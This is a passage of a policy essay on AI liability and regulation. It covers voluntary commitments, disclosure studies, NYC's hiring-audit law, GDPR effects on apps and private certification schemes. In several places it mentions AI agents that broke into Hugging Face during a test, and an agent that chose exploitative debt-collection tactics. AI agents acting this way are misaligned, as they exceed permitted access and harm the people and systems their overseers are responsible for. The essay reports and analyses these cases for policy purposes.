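A duty of care is the main alternative. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a Senate discussion draft from March 2026 that would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Those who took reasonable precautions could be excused, but courts would again have to decide how narrowly to describe what was foreseeable.

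The case for strict liability is strongest when the developer runs the agent itself, as OpenAI did. The developer then chooses the goal, the safeguards and the test environment, so strict liability does not weaken anyone else's incentive to take care. The case is weakest when a deployer's target and data steer a general-purpose model towards misconduct that the developer could not observe. A statute could distinguish between these situations without deciding whether AI as a whole is abnormally dangerous. Even a narrow rule would give developers another reason not to disclose incidents, so it would work best with compulsory reporting.

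### Few rulings and selective disclosure

Most disputes end before a judge decides who was responsible. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued over her son's suicide after he had talked at length with a chatbot. The court let a product liability claim against the developer proceed, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the chatbot was defective. Settlements compensate some victims but give later courts little precedent to follow. Companies also have a reason to settle the cases they expect to lose.

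The lawsuits against OpenAI may take years to resolve, and until then their factual claims are allegations. Much of LASST's account comes from OpenAI's technical report and an independent report by METR, the nonprofit evaluator. California had to rely on similar material because, according to its complaint, OpenAI answered a subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. News reports have said that about 1,200 agents were involved in the incident, but METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that roughly 1,200 had communicated with one another and about 700 had taken part in compromising Hugging Face.

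Nobody knows how many similar incidents have gone unreported, a concern Senator Andy Kim raised at the hearing. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behaviour by agents, but these vary widely in seriousness. A company that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither. To compare developers, regulators would need all of them to search the same way and report incidents using the same definition.

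## Compliance studies: voluntary commitments compared with binding rules

Researchers have counted how many AI companies kept their voluntary promises and how many employers obeyed a binding law on hiring software. Both counts relied mainly on what the companies chose to publish, so the results partly measure openness. They are still the most direct evidence on how law compares with self-regulation, meaning rules that an industry writes and applies to itself, with or without state backing.

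### The case for self-regulation and the case against it

Developers know their models better than any regulator. They can write a voluntary rule in weeks and correct it just as fast, whereas the EU had to pass an amending law to postpone duties in its AI Act. Mistakes also do less harm, because a company can drop a voluntary rule that turns out to be useless. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) add in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary rules let companies try different approaches and follow the same practice in many countries.

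A company that keeps an expensive voluntary commitment is at a disadvantage to a rival that breaks it, because the rival saves the money and faces no penalty. A company can also sign a commitment and change nothing, and the public may believe that somebody has dealt with the problem. Even willing companies can struggle to comply, because voluntary measures seldom change what their suppliers offer. Companies also decide which test results to publish, and a developer can use its expertise to choose an easy test instead of designing a good one.

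### Promises to the White House in 2023

In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments on AI safety, security and public trust to the Biden White House. Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang and colleagues scored all 16. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

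The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had only five months to act. Companies did best on promises that cost little or helped sell the product.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
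| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper gives 22.9% in one place, but only 17% fits the individual scores it reports.) Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They may have good reasons to keep quiet about security, which could explain the first result but not the second, because a reward attracts nobody unless the company advertises it.

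The overall average somewhat overstates compliance. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically passed the four indicators on watermarking. Without those four, the average would be about 47%. The researchers were also generous where the wording was vague. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with a charity, although encryption on its platforms hinders the detection of child abuse.

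In other ways the scores may be too low. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero for security. A high score is also weak evidence of how well a company does what it promised. For example, the indicators recorded whether a company tested its models, but not whether it did so safely. OpenAI had the highest score, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test about 18 months after the period the study covered.

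The study can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, because it has no comparison group and no scores from before 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already matched the promises better. They recommend that future commitments state what would count as keeping them, fit each company's place in the supply chain, and require a public report, for example after six months. A regulator would ask for much the same in a binding rule.

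### What the makers of AI agents disclose

The White House commitments concerned models, whereas *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers finished products that plan and act. Using public documents available by the end of 2025, it records 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The researchers then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Fewer than a quarter replied, and only four sent substantial comments.

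Staufer and colleagues found that companies disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of 30 AI agents. They found no information about outside testing for 23. The companies did cite a general safety framework for 15 agents and publish capability scores for nine. Staufer and colleagues call this greater willingness to publish principles and capability results than evidence about risk a weaker form of "safety-washing".

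Disclosure was worst for business platforms, the products that ordinary firms are most likely to build into their work. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and could not find 66% of it for business platforms, compared with 44% for chat products. Business platforms often leave it to the customer to add safeguards and to tell people that they are dealing with AI. A lender that bought its debt-collection agent this way would have to do more of this work than a ChatGPT user, with less safety information. Staufer and colleagues also found no documented way to stop four agents that can run by themselves.

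Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and a company may test thoroughly without publishing anything. For a deployer, unpublished tests are little better than none, since it can't act on results it never sees. The sample covers popular products and those of large companies, so smaller suppliers may disclose even less. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. The figures support the first claim well. Whether a legal requirement would do better depends on its design and enforcement, as New York City has found.

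### The White House pledge of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a joint commitment. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI.

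Each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls" and to have an independent external auditor assess whether they work. A committee of its board would then review the internal and external auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the standards include protection against unintended access to systems, which had occurred at Hugging Face.

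Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The accord is voluntary, so a company breaks no law by ignoring it. The ten people could embarrass that company, but they could not fine it without a statute. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Senator Andy Kim told a hearing the next day that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that Congress had to ensure they were not "just empty declarations", Roll Call reported.

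US company accounts pass through similar layers of internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes much of that structure compulsory. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts risk prison, and a public body inspects the auditors. The AI accord has the layers but not the legal duties. AI auditors also have no settled standard to apply, so two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same controls.

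The pledge may still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised controls it did not have would risk enforcement. In a negligence case, a court can treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care. If five signatories hired auditors and the sixth did not, a claimant's lawyer would cite that as evidence against the sixth. Both effects depend on outsiders finding out what each company did, and under the reported terms the audits go to the board and do not have to be published.

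### The antitrust suit over slowing AI

Eleven days before the pledge, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs claim the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes the evidence in the complaint. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

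The claimants have to prove an agreement, and four executives can publicly favour the same policy without making one. The claimants accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But if the companies did make an agreement, its safety purpose might not make it lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court said that such arguments should be made to Congress.

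The suit points to a limit on self-regulation. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, so companies would need to agree to slow down together, and such agreements are the most likely to attract an antitrust claim. Amodei had seen this problem and wrote that the government could mediate the talks or at least enable them. The September pledge largely avoids the antitrust risk because each company promised to control and audit its own work and none promised to slow down. However, the pledge does nothing about the competitive pressure that the July statement described.

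### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is a binding rule on deployers. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year (Mayuga, 2025). The employer must hire an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

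The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law does not require a minimum ratio, but an employer that publishes a low one risks a discrimination claim under other laws.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the two documents that the law requires. They found audit results from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but employers with worse results may also have stopped using the tool or kept the audit private.

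Nobody outside a company can tell whether the law applies to it, so these figures don't mean that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city interpreted this narrowly. A tool counts if its output is the only factor in the decision, is the most important factor, or overrides conclusions people reached on other grounds. An employer whose software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants can claim that its recruiters give the interview slightly more weight and decide that it need not publish anything. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because a missing audit could mean that the employer uses no such tool, considers itself exempt or is ignoring the law.

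Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law led some employers to avoid such tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it. These employers therefore had another reason to publish nothing. The law changed their behaviour without penalties, but probably not in the way its drafters intended. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear.

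In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's article, reports that the city checked 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17. The city received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants were unlikely to complain about software they had not been told about. According to the comptroller's own summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the city found violations hardest to identify where employers had disclosed nothing.

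The law's weak point was detection rather than the size of its penalties. A fine can reach $1,500 for each repeated violation, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a year's use could cost more than $500,000. But a company that doesn't expect to be checked has little reason to worry about the amount. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It could also require every large employer to file a short statement, including those that believe they are exempt, who would have to explain why. Failing to file would then be a violation that the city could detect from its own records.

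New York's 5% and the 53% for the White House commitments are not comparable, so they do not show that voluntary rules work better. The 16 companies had volunteered, most were famous, and everyone knew that the promises applied to them, whereas many of the 391 employers may have had no duty under the law. Both studies support the narrower conclusion that a promise or a law reveals little about behaviour unless somebody checks compliance.

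### The cost of a strict rule: apps and the GDPR

Rules can also be too restrictive. The best-known attempt to measure this is *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), a study that tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. The EU's GDPR took effect in May 2018 and limited what app developers could do with personal data.

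About a third of available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, with exits rising from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000. The number of new apps fell by 47%. The researchers' data often picked up a new app only months after its launch, so they estimated this fall by comparing groups of apps launched in different quarters when each group had reached the same age. The natural logarithm of the number of new apps was 0.639 lower after the GDPR, which corresponds to a 47% fall because e^(−0.639) is about 0.53.

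The apps that left mattered little to most people, since they accounted for only about 3% of use. The new apps that were never launched were probably a greater loss, though this depends on how well developers can predict which apps will succeed. Suppose developers launch 100 apps and five become popular. Halving the launches would eliminate none of those five if developers could identify them in advance, but two or three if they could not. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as launches overall, so developers apparently could not predict success very well. The researchers used a model of how people choose between apps to estimate that the GDPR would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%.

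That estimate covers costs but not the value of privacy, which the law was meant to protect. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they report some improvement in privacy. Weighted by use, the share of new apps asking for sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location or contacts, fell from 57% to 47%, although part of the fall continued an earlier trend. The 32% therefore does not show whether the GDPR was worthwhile. A similar study of debt-collection agents would count every product a rule kept off the market but not the relief of the customers it protected.

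It is also uncertain how much of the change the GDPR caused. Janßen and colleagues looked for a part of the world that the law had not affected and could not find one. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU. They take this to mean that the law had effects far beyond Europe, but the numbers would be the same if something else had removed apps everywhere.

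Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, think that Google's own policies, rather than the GDPR, caused the fall in the number of apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and it began removing old and poor-quality ones. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day in late March 2018, and about half a million more by the end of April, all before the GDPR applied. This timing is a serious problem for Janßen and colleagues' explanation, because their theory predicts that developers would withdraw existing apps when the law took effect and not earlier. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no comparable drop.

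The criticism is weaker for new apps. Kollnig and Binns suggest that Google's stricter reviews and changed search results discouraged launches, but Janßen and colleagues show that launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's policies did not apply. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in 11 had decided not to release a finished app because of the GDPR. The evidence that the GDPR reduced launches is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it drove out a third of existing apps, though the exact size of both effects is uncertain.

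If Kollnig and Binns are right about the removals, a private company deleted hundreds of thousands of products under rules it wrote itself, and published so little about the deletions that economists attributed them to a law. Self-regulation can restrict a market as heavily as public rules do, with fewer ways to appeal or to see what happened.

### Private regulators with government approval

Some proposals try to keep the industry's speed and expertise while adding outside enforcement. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. If the body confirmed that a developer met a heightened standard of care, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model could not sue the developer for damages. This immunity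 would not cover claims under consumer protection or civil rights law. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, followed a similar model.

The private bodies could hire specialists at market salaries, which the EU's AI Office can't do, and change a standard without waiting for a legislature. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by exchanging it directly. The lawsuit over slowing AI makes sharing information this way look more valuable than it did in 2025.

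Whether developers would join depends on how much they expect to pay in claims for misuse. If certification costs $5 million a year, a developer that expects to pay $3 million in claims will stay out, and one that expects to pay $20 million will join. The victims then bear that $20 million themselves unless the certified precautions prevent the harm, so protection from lawsuits benefits the public only if the standards are strict. More developers would join if Congress passed one of the 2026 bills that expand their liability.

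Competition between regulators could make their standards lax. A developer that can choose its regulator has reason to pick the most lenient one, and a regulator that loses customers by being strict will be tempted to relax its standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities whose issuers had chosen and paid them, and many of those securities later failed.

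Ball's main safeguard is public supervision of the private bodies. The government would review them periodically and could withdraw the licence of any that ignored violations, and a developer that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose its protection. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who proposed a market in private regulators in 2019, would go further. The government would set the outcomes that every private regulator had to achieve, and companies would have to sign up with one, though they could still choose the most lenient.

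Both sets of safeguards rely on an official noticing that a private body has become too lenient. New York City missed most of the problems at 32 companies, and judging the quality of a frontier developer's certificate is much harder than looking for a document on a website. A government could make the task easier by having a second body recheck a random sample of certificates, or by moving developers between private bodies every few years so that none depends on pleasing a particular client.

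AI agents also make it harder to say what counts as misuse. A criminal who uses a model to write fraudulent emails has clearly misused it. But the lender in the debt-collection example gave a lawful instruction, and the agent chose the harmful tactic itself. If a court called that misuse by the customer, the developer would not be held responsible for the tactic its model chose. If the court did not, the protection would cover much less of what developers fear. Ball's scheme would not have protected OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, because no customer was involved.

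### Evaluators inside the companies

Another way to check a developer's claims is to place outside evaluators within the company. Marius Hobbhahn, founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, recommended this to the Senate in September 2026. Roll Call reported that he wanted Congress to require such evaluations while companies develop models and use them internally. He also recommended preserving agents' written reasoning, so that others can trace what an agent did and why.

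Such a rule would directly address selective disclosure, because an evaluator inside the company could see results that the company would never have published. It would also cover models before their release, and the models that broke into Hugging Face had not yet been released. The public might not see all the evidence, since some of it could help rivals or hackers, and would then have to trust the evaluator's summary.

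A developer could also invite evaluators in, but an evaluator whose access depends on a contract may hesitate to publish something that could end the contract. The examiners whom US regulators station inside large banks are in a stronger position because they have a legal right to be there and report to an agency that can order changes. Hobbhahn's organisation would probably gain work from a compulsory scheme, but such a scheme would also make evaluators less dependent on the goodwill of the companies they examine. The law would have to settle who chooses and pays the evaluators, since a developer that can replace its evaluator every year has much the same power as one that can choose its regulator.

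A developer's evaluators can find out whether a model tends to exploit signs of distress, but they can't see what target a lender gives its agent or which customer notes the lender supplies. A separate supervisor would still need to oversee the lender's conduct.
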